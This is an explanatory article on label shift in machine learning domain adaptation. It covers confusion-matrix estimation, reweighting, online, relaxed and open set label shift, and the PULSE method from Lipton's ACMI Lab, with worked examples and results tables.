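# Domain adaptation beyond classic label shift: the ACMI Lab's work on online, relaxed, open set and latent label shift and on missingness shift

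## Label shift: the standard assumption and how it is used

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers trained on one population, the source, and used on another, the target. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", after training on examples whose correct class, or label, is already known. In the usual form of the problem, the target data are inputs without labels, such as X-rays without diagnoses. Target labels are usually missing because they are slow and expensive to collect, and because a hospital that already had a confirmed diagnosis for every new patient would have little use for the classifier.

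Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) open *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* with a case of this kind. A team trains a pneumonia classifier in August on the previous year's X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for several months the classifier flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the patients must have. But 5% is a poor estimate of how many have pneumonia, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare underestimates its probability in doubtful cases. The true rate could well be higher. The hospital needs an estimate of that rate and a classifier that takes it into account.

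### Why the problem needs assumptions

Without some assumption about how the two populations relate, no method can supply either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved this with a simple construction on a line. The source occupies the odd multiples of some tiny step, all with label 0, and the target occupies the even multiples. Suppose the target points could either all have label 1 or all have label 0. A learner that sees labelled source points and unlabelled target points receives the same data in both cases, however many points it sees. Whatever its classifier gets right in one case it gets wrong in the other, so for any algorithm the two error rates add up to 1 and at least one of them is a half or more.

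The construction lacks identifiability. A quantity is identifiable when the observable distributions determine it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. In domain adaptation, the observable distributions are the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source and the distribution of inputs alone in the target. An assumption is useful if it rules out all but one of the target distributions consistent with what is observed.

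Two assumptions dominate the literature. In what follows, x is an input, y is its label, and p and q are probabilities in the source and the target, respectively.

- Under **covariate shift** the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same: q(y|x) = p(y|x).
- Under **label shift** the class proportions p(y), which the papers call the label marginal, change while the class-conditional distributions p(x|y) stay the same: q(x|y) = p(x|y). There may be more pneumonia about, but pneumonia looks as it always did.

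Whether label shift or covariate shift is the more reasonable assumption depends largely on the direction of causation between inputs and labels. Diseases cause symptoms, and an outbreak changes how many people are sick but presumably not how the disease affects the lungs, so label shift fits. Covariate shift would be a bad assumption here, as Lipton and colleagues show with a classifier whose only input is whether the patient coughs. Few people who cough in an ordinary month have pneumonia, but many more of them do during an epidemic, whereas under covariate shift the probability of pneumonia given a cough would stay the same.

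Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that several assumptions can fit the same data and still call for different actions. If the January clinic sees more coughs because of a cold unrelated to pneumonia, the old probabilities may still be right, but if the cause is a pneumonia outbreak, they need revising.

Assuming the wrong kind of shift can greatly increase a classifier's error. A common remedy under covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples whose inputs resemble the target's. Ben-David and colleagues built two tasks that provide a learner with identical data. This weighting reduces the target error from 100% to nearly zero in the first task but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the second. The second task violates covariate shift, which the learner cannot detect from the available data.

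Covariate shift is not sufficient by itself. It holds trivially in the odd-and-even construction, because no input occurs in both populations. It becomes useful when the source covers the inputs found in the target. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) note in *RLSbench* that sound methods exist for both covariate shift and label shift when the populations overlap. For label shift, the relevant overlap is in classes.

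### Estimating the new proportions

Under label shift, one only needs to estimate the target's class proportions, which for k classes are k numbers that sum to one. Several earlier methods tried to do this by modelling p(x|y) directly or by matching the whole distribution of inputs, which is hard when each input is an image with thousands of pixels. Lipton and colleagues proposed black box shift estimation, which replaces each input with the label a classifier predicts for it.

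The procedure starts with labelled source examples held out from training. Running the classifier on them yields a confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class for inputs of each true class. The next step is to run the same classifier on the unlabelled target inputs and record how often it predicts each class. The last step is to solve for the target class proportions that, given the confusion matrix, would produce those prediction frequencies.

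This works because a predicted label depends on the true class only through the input. If pneumonia X-rays look the same in both populations, the classifier flags the same fraction of them in both. With ŷ for the predicted label,

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y),

where the sum runs over the true classes y. There is one such equation for each predicted class, and the only unknowns are the target proportions q(y).

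Take two classes, A and B. On the source, the classifier labels 90% of true A as A, and it also labels 20% of true B as A. On the target it labels 34% of all inputs as A. If q is the unknown share of A in the target, then

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34

0.7q = 0.14

q = 0.2.

So A makes up 20% of the target, not the 34% we would get by simply counting predictions. Among 1,000 target inputs, 200 are A and 800 are B. The classifier correctly labels 180 of the A inputs as A and wrongly labels 160 of the B inputs as A, so it predicts A for 340 inputs, or 34%.

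Epidemiologists have long used the two-class version to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives a formula that subtracts the test's false-positive rate from the share of positive results, then divides by the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. Here that is (0.34 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 0.2 again. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that they learned of a 1966 antecedent in epidemiology only after submitting their paper. They contributed the theory for modern classifiers and high-dimensional inputs, along with tests on images. They artificially changed the class proportions in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared their estimator with kernel mean matching, the leading method at the time. Kernel mean matching could handle only about 8,000 examples, because the computation it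 needs grows with the cube of their number, and its error appeared to fall more slowly as data accumulated.

Two conditions have to hold for the equations to have the right answer and no other.

The confusion matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means only that the classifier labels true A examples as A at a different rate than it labels true B examples as A. If both rates were 50%, it would label half of the target as A whatever the proportions were. The classifier need not be accurate, but a weak one makes the estimate of q more sensitive to error. In the example, the last step divides by 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the observed 34% becomes an error of about 1.4 points in q. With rates of 55% and 45%, the same error would become ten points. Lipton and colleagues proved an error bound that shrinks as the source and target samples grow, and increases without limit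 as the confusion matrix gets closer to having no inverse.

The analyst can sometimes fix this by using the classifier's probabilities instead of its hard predictions, or by merging the classes it confuses and no longer estimating them separately. But no classifier can help unless the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, so that no class looks exactly like a mixture of the others. Garg and colleagues state this requirement in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*.

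Every class in the target must also be present in the source. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, consider what would happen to a diagnostic system if a new disease such as COVID-19 arrived. The confusion matrix has no entry for the new disease. The classifier gives each patient who has it one of the old labels, so these patients are counted as cases of the old diseases when the equations are solved.

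Behind both conditions stands label shift itself, and the arithmetic depends on it completely. Suppose that the appearance of B has changed, so that the classifier now labels 30% of true B as A instead of 20%. The same observed 34% would then mean that q is about 0.07, a third of the original answer. An analyst who still believed in the 20% would get q = 0.2 and no warning. (A warning does come if the classifier labels less than 20% or more than 90% of the target as A, since the solution then falls below zero or above one, though a small sample can produce the same effect by chance.)

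This is a realistic worry. Garg and colleagues observe in *RLSbench* that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the rate of positive cases changed along with treatment, the age of the infected and the virus's genes. An analyst can verify on source data that the confusion matrix is invertible, but can't check the other requirements directly because they concern the target, whose labels are unavailable. Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check, which is to weight the source examples by the estimated change in their class's share and see whether the weighted inputs resemble the target's. If they differ by more than sampling error can explain, label shift is a poor approximation.

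### Correcting the classifier

Knowing the new proportions, one can correct the classifier's probabilities with Bayes' rule. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, give the derivation in a single line. In the target,

q(y|x) = q(y) q(x|y) / q(x).

Label shift allows p(x|y) to stand in for q(x|y), and Bayes' rule in the source turns p(x|y) into p(y|x) p(x) / p(y). The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every class, so it disappears once the probabilities sum to one, and what remains is

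q(y|x) ∝ [q(y)/p(y)] × p(y|x),

where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". This is reweighting: multiply each class probability by the ratio of that class's target proportion to its source proportion, then rescale so that the results sum to one.

If the source in the example with A and B contained equal numbers of each, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for B. An input that scored 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B now gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A and 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 for B. Dividing 0.24 by the total of 0.88 gives A a new score of about 0.27, so the best label for this input is now B, because A has become rare. A is now the better guess only if its original score was above 0.8, so every input that scored between 0.5 and 0.8 for A changes its label to B.

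Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* described the rule in 2002, before the estimator existed, for classifiers whose training data misrepresent the real class proportions. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues instead used the ratios to retrain the classifier, weighting each training example according to its class. Reweighting the outputs avoids retraining but relies more on the classifier's probabilities. The figure of 0.27 is right only if about 60% of the source inputs that score 0.6 for A really are A. Neural networks usually lack this property, called calibration, until their outputs are adjusted after training.

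The best way to estimate the proportions also depends on calibration. Saerens and colleagues had proposed maximum-likelihood estimation, which uses all the classifier's predicted probabilities for each target input to find the class proportions that make the observed inputs most probable. With an uncalibrated neural network, this method does worse than the confusion-matrix method. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), found that it does better after suitable calibration, across a range of datasets and shifts.

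*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* explained the advantage of maximum likelihood over black box shift estimation. Garg and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood converges to the right answer if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible, which black box shift estimation also requires. They then showed that a confusion matrix is itself a crude form of calibration, which loses information because it counts an input that scored 0.51 for A and one that scored 0.99 equally as "A". When they gave maximum likelihood only this coarse information, its advantage disappeared. With finer calibration, its mean squared error was two to ten times lower than that of the alternatives, depending on the size of the shift.

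### The lab and its five departures

Much of this work comes from the Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab, which Zachary Lipton directs at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's page *Zachary Lipton* also lists him as chief technology officer of Abridge, a medical AI company. Saurabh Garg and Sivaraman Balakrishnan each co-wrote four of the five papers that take the lab beyond classic label shift. Helen Zhou, Manley Roberts, Pranav Mani and Dheeraj Baby (of the University of California, Santa Barbara) are first or joint first authors of some of them. According to ACMI Lab's page *Zachary Lipton*, one theme of the research is to use the causal structure behind the data with algorithms that still work alongside deep learning.

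Classic label shift assumes a single shift, a fixed p(x|y), a complete set of classes, labeled source data and no change in how features are recorded. Each of the five papers changes one of these assumptions. *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift* (Roberts, Mani and colleagues, 2022) uses no labels. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) keeps the patients and their outcomes the same and changes only what the records include.

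| Setting | What the classic picture assumes | What changes | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online label shift | A single shift | Class proportions keep moving | Baby and colleagues |
| Relaxed label shift | Fixed class-conditional distributions | Classes also change somewhat in appearance | Garg and colleagues, *RLSbench* |
| Open set label shift | A complete set of classes | The target may contain a class that the source lacks | Garg and colleagues, *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* |
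| Latent label shift | Labels in the source | No population has labels | Roberts and colleagues |
| Missingness shift | Unchanged recording of features | Features go unrecorded at different rates | Zhou and colleagues |

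## When proportions keep moving or classes change appearance: online and relaxed label shift

The confusion-matrix method needs a batch of target inputs collected while the class proportions stay fixed, which a clinic may never have. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, give the example of a classifier that distinguishes flu from hay fever. The symptoms overlap all year, but the relative frequency of the two diseases changes with the seasons and with outbreaks, and patients want an answer when they arrive.

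They called this problem online label shift. The classifier trains once on labelled source data, then receives unlabelled inputs a few at a time. The class proportions may change from one step to the next. As in classic label shift, the examples within each class, such as flu cases, look the same throughout.

### What counts as doing well

Researchers usually judge online methods by their regret, the extra loss a method incurs compared with some benchmark, so the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues compared their methods with the best single reweighting of the classifier, chosen in hindsight for the whole period. Suppose that class A makes up 90% of inputs for 500 steps and 10% for the next 500. The best fixed reweighting is a compromise between the two halves and may treat the classes as equally common, which is wrong at every step.

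Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, objected that a fixed classifier can't be expected to do well in a changing environment. They instead used dynamic regret, which compares the method at each step with the best choice for that step.

Both groups used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that reduces the estimated loss. Their guarantees require the loss to be convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so that the descent can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. Wu and colleagues adjusted the reweighting and observed that the loss was approximately convex, but had to assume that it was exactly so. Bai and colleagues adjusted the classifier's own parameters and chose a loss that is convex in them, which works for a linear model or the last layer of a neural network, but not for a decision tree or several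 layers of a network at once.

Baby and colleagues kept dynamic regret as the performance measure but dropped the convexity requirement. They leave the classifier unchanged and estimate the current class proportions separately, which is a convex problem regardless of the classifier's internal structure. They then reweight the classifier's outputs using the latest estimate. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

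### Estimating proportions from one input at a time

In the earlier example with classes A and B, we found A's share of the target by subtracting 0.2 from the fraction of inputs predicted as A and dividing by 0.7. With a single input, that fraction is either one or zero:

prediction A: (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14

prediction B: (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.29.

Neither number is a possible proportion, but if 34% of predictions are A, the two average to 0.2, which is the right answer. Wu and colleagues proved that, for any number of classes, each estimate is unbiased (correct on average) for the proportions at the moment the input arrives, provided that the confusion matrix is invertible. Baby and colleagues use the same formula with the classifier's probabilities in place of its hard predictions.

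A single estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.68 in this example. Averaging 100 of them brings that down to 0.07, but if the proportions moved while the 100 inputs were arriving, the average is partly out of date. A shorter window makes the average more current but noisier. The best length depends on how fast the proportions are moving, which nobody knows in advance.

Baby and colleagues therefore avoid choosing a window by using an existing online regression method that starts a new running average at every step and keeps all the old ones going. The method outputs a weighted mixture of these averages. When a new noisy estimate comes in, each average loses weight according to its squared distance from that estimate. While the proportions are steady, the long-running averages are the least noisy and do best. After an abrupt change, they are consistently wrong, and the weight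 moves to averages that started after the change.

### The regret bound

With this method, total dynamic regret grows at a rate of at most

T^(2/3) V^(1/3),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. T is the number of steps and V is the total movement of the class proportions, added up over all classes and steps. If A goes from 0.2 to 0.5 while B goes from 0.8 to 0.5, that adds 0.6 to V.

A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Averaging over w steps leaves noise of about 1/√w. During those steps, the proportions move by about wV/T if the movement is spread evenly. These two errors are equal when w = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then (V/T)^(1/3). Over T steps, the error adds up to T^(2/3) V^(1/3). With T = 1,000 and V = 1, the window is 100 steps and the error per step is about 0.1.

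So if V stays fixed while T grows, the regret per step shrinks towards zero. If the proportions move by a similar amount at every step, V grows along with T and the regret per step never goes away. No cleverer algorithm would change this. Baby and colleagues proved a matching lower bound: there are a loss and a way of moving the proportions that force regret of this order on every algorithm. (Both bounds also contain a term of order √T, which takes over when the proportions barely move.)

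Bai and colleagues had already reached the same rate for convex losses. Baby and colleagues added the freedom to use other classifiers. Their theorem assumes that the confusion matrix is known exactly. In practice, they estimate it from labelled source data and can neglect the resulting error only if the number of steps is at most on the order of the square root of the number of source examples.

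### Does it help in practice?

Baby and colleagues ran the method on synthetic data, four image collections and a set of scientific papers sorted by subject. Each run had 1,000 steps with 10 inputs per step. The researchers moved the class proportions between two fixed mixes, in some runs by abrupt switches at random moments and in others in smooth waves. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

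| Method | Abrupt switches | Smooth waves |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16% | 16% |
| Best fixed reweighting, chosen in hindsight | 12% | 11% |
| Best earlier online method | 11% | 11% |
| Baby and colleagues | 10% | 11% |
| Reweighting with the true proportions | 5.4% | 5.8% |

The new method improves on earlier ones by one point when the proportions jump and not at all when they drift. The strongest earlier methods, from Wu and colleagues, simply average all past estimates or the last 100. The new method tracked abrupt changes more closely: its estimates of the proportions had a mean squared error of 0.17, against 0.25 for the best earlier method. But knowing the true proportions would have nearly halved the remaining classification error.

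The comparison also depends on how much labelled data the analyst sets aside. In the main experiments, only 2% of the source data was used to compute the confusion matrix and update the competing methods. Baby and colleagues defend this by arguing that practitioners would rather train on their labelled data than hold it back. When they made ten times as much available, the result on satellite photographs with abrupt switches reversed, with an error of 7.7% for Bai and colleagues' gradient method and 9.4% for the new method. But gradient methods that update the classifier's parameters can't be used with a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. With a random forest classifying handwritten digits, the new method had 13% error, against 14% for a method that averages recent estimates.

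One dataset, the SHL locomotion data, has a naturally occurring shift. It covers people standing still, walking, running, cycling and travelling by car or bus, and the mix of activities changes over 7,000 steps as it did in the original recordings. Baby and colleagues plot the results and describe them as similar to those for the simulated shifts.

They also studied a variant in which the true labels arrive after each prediction, so the learner can retrain on past examples, weighting each by the estimated change in its class's share. A version that instead keeps training the existing classifier needed 5 to 15 times less computation and performed competitively.

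Later theory has mostly strengthened the guarantee. Dynamic regret adds up excess error over time, so a method can have low regret overall and still do badly on the day of an outbreak. Reeve (2024), in *An adaptive transfer learning perspective on classification in non-stationary environments*, bounded the error at any given time while matching the earlier guarantees on average. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, bounded the error in estimating the latest value of a drifting sequence. They replaced sliding averages with wavelets, which can describe some complicated trends with a few numbers. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, developed a Bayesian estimator for streams and found a trade-off between its speed of convergence and its accuracy.

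Updating the classifier's features improved accuracy much more. In *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), including Baby, noticed that existing methods never updated the features a network extracts from its inputs. They updated these features by training the network to recognise rotations of the incoming images, which needs no labels. On CIFAR-10 with smooth waves, this cut the error of Baby and colleagues' method from 12.02% to 7.45%. Without feature updates, the six methods they tried had errors between 11.5% and 13.7%, so the choice of tracking algorithm mattered less than whether the features were updated. The updates raised the running time from one minute to about four.

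Shifting class proportions are still a problem for large pretrained models. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) examines methods for adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together. Most methods got worse as the skew in class proportions increased, but StatA and MOON, which were designed for such streams, benefited increasingly. When each class arrived separately, StatA reached 53.5% accuracy and MOON reached 71.0%.

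### When classes also change appearance

Everything so far depends on p(x|y) staying fixed. That is a lot to ask if the target images come from another hospital, where the scanner may produce pictures of a different brightness or resolution. Relaxed label shift, the setting of *RLSbench*, allows for this. The class proportions can change arbitrarily, and the appearance of each class can change a little. Formally, Garg and colleagues require that

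D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε for every class y,

where D is some measure of the distance between two distributions and ε is a small number.

The old estimator is then biased, as it was when B changed in the earlier example. Suppose instead that A has changed, so that the classifier recognises only 70% of true A, down from 90%, and still labels 20% of true B as A. If A's true share of the target is 0.8, the classifier predicts A for

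0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

of the inputs. An analyst who uses the old confusion matrix gets (0.60 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.57. More data will only make this wrong answer more precise.

A biased estimate can still be better than none. If the source contained equal numbers of A and B, reweighting labels an input A when its original score for A exceeds one minus A's estimated share. The threshold is 0.5 without adaptation. The biased estimate lowers it to 0.43, which is an improvement but falls short of the 0.2 that the true share would give. If A's share had instead stayed at 0.5, the classifier would predict A for 45% of inputs, the estimator would return 0.36, and the threshold would rise to 0.64. The analyst would then be correcting for a shift that did not happen, and would make A, which the classifier already underpredicted, even harder to recognise.

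Correct class proportions can be insufficient when the classes themselves change. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) includes an experiment with five classes of points in a plane, where the variance of every class is 20% larger in the target data. Prediction sets designed to contain the right label 90% of the time contained it less often than that at every sample size, even with the true class weights.

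### The RLSbench experiments

Deep learning researchers have many methods for handling changes in appearance, but have mostly tested them on benchmarks where class proportions hardly change. Some methods train a network so that a domain discriminator, a classifier that predicts which population an input came from, can't use the network's features to distinguish source from target. This is risky when proportions differ. If class A makes up half of the source and 80% of the target, the network can match the two populations only by giving some target A inputs features like those of source B inputs. Other methods train on the classifier's own predicted labels for the target inputs, or adjust a few parameters of a trained network to suit the target.

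Garg and colleagues compared 13 methods on 14 datasets, including photographs, satellite images, tumour slides, online comments and hospital records. The datasets supplied 56 pairs of source and target populations with real differences in appearance, such as those between images from different hospitals. The researchers also changed the class proportions by resampling the target. They drew the new proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that sum to one, and varied how much they tended to differ from the original ones. This gave 560 source-target pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

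They also tried adding two corrections to the existing methods:

1. During training, balance the classes. For the source this is easy because the labels are known. For the target, predict a label for every input at the start of each pass through the data, then sample equally from each predicted class.
2. After training, estimate the target's class proportions with the resulting classifier and reweight its outputs.

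Balancing allows the method to focus on differences in appearance, and reweighting then restores the proportions that balancing removed. Garg and colleagues claim only to be the first to combine these corrections and test them this widely, not to have invented either one.

Balancing depends on the accuracy of the predicted labels, and the reweighting step uses estimators whose assumptions no longer hold. The resulting errors can build up in a stream. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses streams of corrupted images that stay skewed long enough for prediction biases to accumulate, with ratios of common to rare classes of up to 250 to 1.

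Without the corrections, most methods in *RLSbench* beat the source-only classifier when the proportions changed little or not at all, but under the most severe shifts, all but one of the methods applied to images did worse than it. The corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

The benefit came mainly from balancing in some cases and from reweighting in others. Balancing rarely did harm. Reweighting slightly hurt three of the image methods when the proportions had changed little, as one would expect if changes in appearance were producing false estimates of the kind calculated above. Reweighting helped the same three methods significantly when the shift was severe. Older methods with both corrections also outperformed methods designed for relaxed label shift, some of which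 often did worse than the source-only classifier.

The best method depended on the type of data. With the corrections, FixMatch, which trains on its own confident predictions, did best overall on images, and a method based on a domain discriminator did best on tabular data. On text, the source-only classifier with reweighting and no other adaptation did best.

Some of these differences are hard to separate from how researchers run their experiments. Training a network for too long can reduce its accuracy on the target, but without target labels researchers can't tell when to stop. Garg and colleagues stopped when accuracy on held-out source data was highest, and compared this with stopping based on target accuracy. The stopping rule alone changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, as much as many of the gains from the corrections. Studies that use target labels to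 choose settings without saying so can therefore make a method look considerably better than it would be in use.

It is unclear how far the results carry over to a real deployment, because the changes in appearance are natural but every large change in proportions is simulated. In a real epidemic, appearance and proportions can change together, as they did with COVID-19, and random resampling within each class can't reproduce that.

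Garg and colleagues also did not measure ε. They acknowledge that this is difficult with a finite sample, and that they lack a rigorous description of how appearance changes in the benchmarks. The changes may not be small. They describe the shift between CIFAR-10 and a later replication of its test set as relatively benign, but *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) expresses doubt, based on inspection of the images, that this kind of pair meets the assumption of a small ε, and simulates milder changes instead.

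## When one class or every class lacks labels: open set and latent label shift

Online and relaxed label shift both assume that the source has labelled examples of every class in the target. Open set label shift, which Garg and colleagues introduced, drops this assumption to cover cases such as the arrival of a new disease. The source contains k known classes. The target may contain one more, with any share and any appearance. The proportions of the known classes may also change, but each known class looks the same in both populations. The goal is to estimate every class's share of the target and to train a classifier for all k + 1 classes.

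If the new class's share is zero, open set label shift is ordinary label shift. If there is only one known class, it is positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, where the learner has labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class and another. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ecology. Field surveys record places where a species is present, while the rest of the region is an unlabelled mixture of places where it is present and where it is absent.

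### When the data determine the new class's share

Suppose a known class produces two inputs equally often, and the first input makes up 40% of the target and the second makes up 60%. A new class could account for 20% of the target. The known class would then supply 40 percentage points of each input, and the new class would supply the other 20 points of the second. But the new class could also account for 60% of the target. The known class would then supply 20 points of each input, and the new class would supply the remaining 20 points of the first and 40 points of the second. Any share from 20% to 100% fits the target proportions, and more data will not narrow this range.

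Now suppose we know that the new class never produces the first input. The 40% of target examples with that input must then all come from the known class. The known class produces it half the time, so it makes up 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the target and the new class makes up 20%. The first input is an anchor region for the known class, meaning a set of inputs that only that class can produce.

Once the shares are known, subtracting the known classes, weighted by their shares, from the target's distribution leaves the distribution of the new class, up to scale. Bayes' rule then gives the ideal classifier.

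Garg and colleagues proved that, as long as every class has some share of the target, a unique answer requires a condition they call weak positivity. It holds when there is a set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which the known classes are linearly independent. This condition is not sufficient, because the learner doesn't know which set it is. In one of their examples, with two known classes and five possible inputs, the same data fit either a new class of 40% and known classes of 30% each, or a new class of 31% and known classes of 19% and 50%. Each solution has a different set of inputs that the new class never produces.

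Two stronger conditions are each sufficient:

- **Strong positivity:** every known class has an anchor region. The learner can then find each class's share separately, as in the example above.
- **Separability:** the new class never produces an input that a known class can produce. The known classes may overlap with one another, and the learner solves for their shares jointly, much as in classic label shift.

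Under strong positivity, the learner doesn't need to know where the anchor regions are. It can divide each input's frequency in the target by its frequency within the known class. In the example, these ratios are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Outside the anchor region, other classes add to the target's frequency and raise the ratio, so the smallest ratio is the known class's share of the target.

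Neither condition implies the other, and Garg and colleagues constructed a problem that satisfies neither but still has a unique solution. They did not determine exactly which problems have a unique solution.

### Why separate PU problems go wrong

Strong positivity suggests a simple method, which treats each known class in turn as positive and everything else in the target as negative, then solves the resulting PU problem. The method estimates the new class's share as one minus the sum of the k estimated shares of the known classes, and it assigns an input to the new class if all k classifiers reject it.

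With images, the learner can't compute a ratio for every input, since no image is likely to occur twice. Garg and others had earlier developed a method for this purpose, best-bin estimation, which uses a classifier's scores instead. If 50% of the labelled A examples score above 0.9 for A, and 20% of the target inputs do, the estimated share of A is 0.2/0.5 = 40%. This estimate is right if every target input above the threshold is an A. If one of those 20 percentage points comes from other classes, the true share is 38%. A higher threshold usually gives a purer group but leaves fewer examples to count, so the method picks the threshold that minimises the ratio plus a margin for sampling error.

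Impurity always biases the estimate of a known class's share upward. Each error may be small, but all k of them are subtracted from the new class's share. With 85 known classes, an average overestimate of about 0.35 percentage points would reduce the estimated share of a new class that makes up 30% of the target to roughly zero.

Something like this seems to have happened when Garg and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They treated 85 classes as known and merged the other 15 into one new class. The error in the new class's estimated share was 0.298, which equals the true share, so an estimate of zero would give the same error. The classifiers, by contrast, assigned too many images to the new class. They recognised 99% of the images from the new class but only 23% of those from known classes, because an image counts as new unless at least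 one classifier accepts it.

### PULSE

Garg and colleagues' own method, PULSE, reduces the problem to a single PU problem:

1. **Estimate the relative proportions of the known classes.** Train an ordinary classifier on the source and apply best-bin estimation to each class, then rescale the results to sum to one. If the true shares of A and B are 40% and 20%, and the estimates are 44% and 22%, the ratio of two to one is still correct. (The confusion-matrix method would not work here, because it would need to know which target inputs belong to known classes.)
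2. **Resample the source to match.** The target is now a mixture of two things, the resampled source and the new class.
3. **Solve one PU problem.** Train a discriminator to separate the resampled source from the new class. A flexible network could simply memorise the known-class examples in the target and treat them as new. To prevent this, each pass through the data drops the target examples that look most like known classes, in a number set by the current estimate of the known classes' share. Best-bin estimation then updates that share, and the two steps alternate.
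4. **Combine the classifiers.** Suppose that the discriminator gives an input a 0.7 chance of belonging to a known class, and the source classifier, after reweighting, gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The final probabilities are 0.42 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.30 for the new class.

If each class has a score threshold above which its group is pure, the total error in the shares from the first step's estimator is at most of order

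√(k³/n) + √(k²/m),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where n and m are the numbers of source and target examples. So even in the favourable case, the data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grow quickly with the number of classes.

The experiments are semi-synthetic. Garg and colleagues took seven labelled datasets, held out some classes to merge into the new one, and split the rest at random between source and target. On DermNet, for example, 18 skin diseases are known and five others form the new class. They compared PULSE with methods for open set domain adaptation, an older field that allows new classes but usually makes no precise assumption about how the known ones change. These are the accuracies on the target, in percent:

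| Dataset | Source-only | Best open set baseline | Separate PU problems | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 67.1 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 46.6 | 47.3 | 36.3 | 63.4 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 32.0 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 58.0 |
| Newsgroups-20 (text) | 39.3 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 62.2 |
| Tabula Muris (mouse cells) | 33.8 | 76.5 | 85.9 | 87.8 |
| BreakHis (breast tumours) | 70.0 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 79.1 |
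| DermNet (skin diseases) | 41.4 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

PULSE has the highest accuracy on all seven datasets. Garg and colleagues describe the improvement over open set methods as 10 to 25%, which is somewhat generous, since the gain over the best baseline ranges from 5.1 points on DermNet to 18.8 on Newsgroups-20 and is below 10 points on both medical image collections. PULSE is not always the best at estimating the new class's share. On CIFAR-100 its estimate was off by 7.8 points, while a plain discriminator between source and target, which ignores any shift among the known classes, was off by 4.6.

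Solving separate PU problems also works better than PULSE when there are few known classes, as would be expected if errors accumulate across the problems. When Garg and colleagues moved more of CIFAR-10's classes into the new class, so that it made up 58% of the target, solving separate PU problems reached 89.9% accuracy and PULSE reached 83.7%.

The open set baselines ran with default settings, which may have lowered their accuracy. Several of them classify an input as new when the classifier's uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, and the right threshold depends on how common the new class is. With the best possible threshold, the strongest baseline's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.4% to 75.6%. That is still ten points below PULSE, and finding this threshold would require target labels. PULSE avoids guessing a threshold by estimating the new class's share, but it relies heavily on its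 PU techniques. Replacing them with the next best alternatives cut its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.4% to 30.1%.

### When anchor regions or fixed appearances fail

Strong positivity is a strict requirement. If each class follows a normal distribution, for instance, every class can produce every input, however rarely, so no class has an anchor region. Liu and colleagues drop the need for anchor regions and instead assume that each class's density equals that of a baseline class multiplied by the exponential of a linear function of chosen features. The new class may then overlap with the known ones, and the data still determine every class's share. The method also gives confidence intervals for these shares, which PULSE does not.

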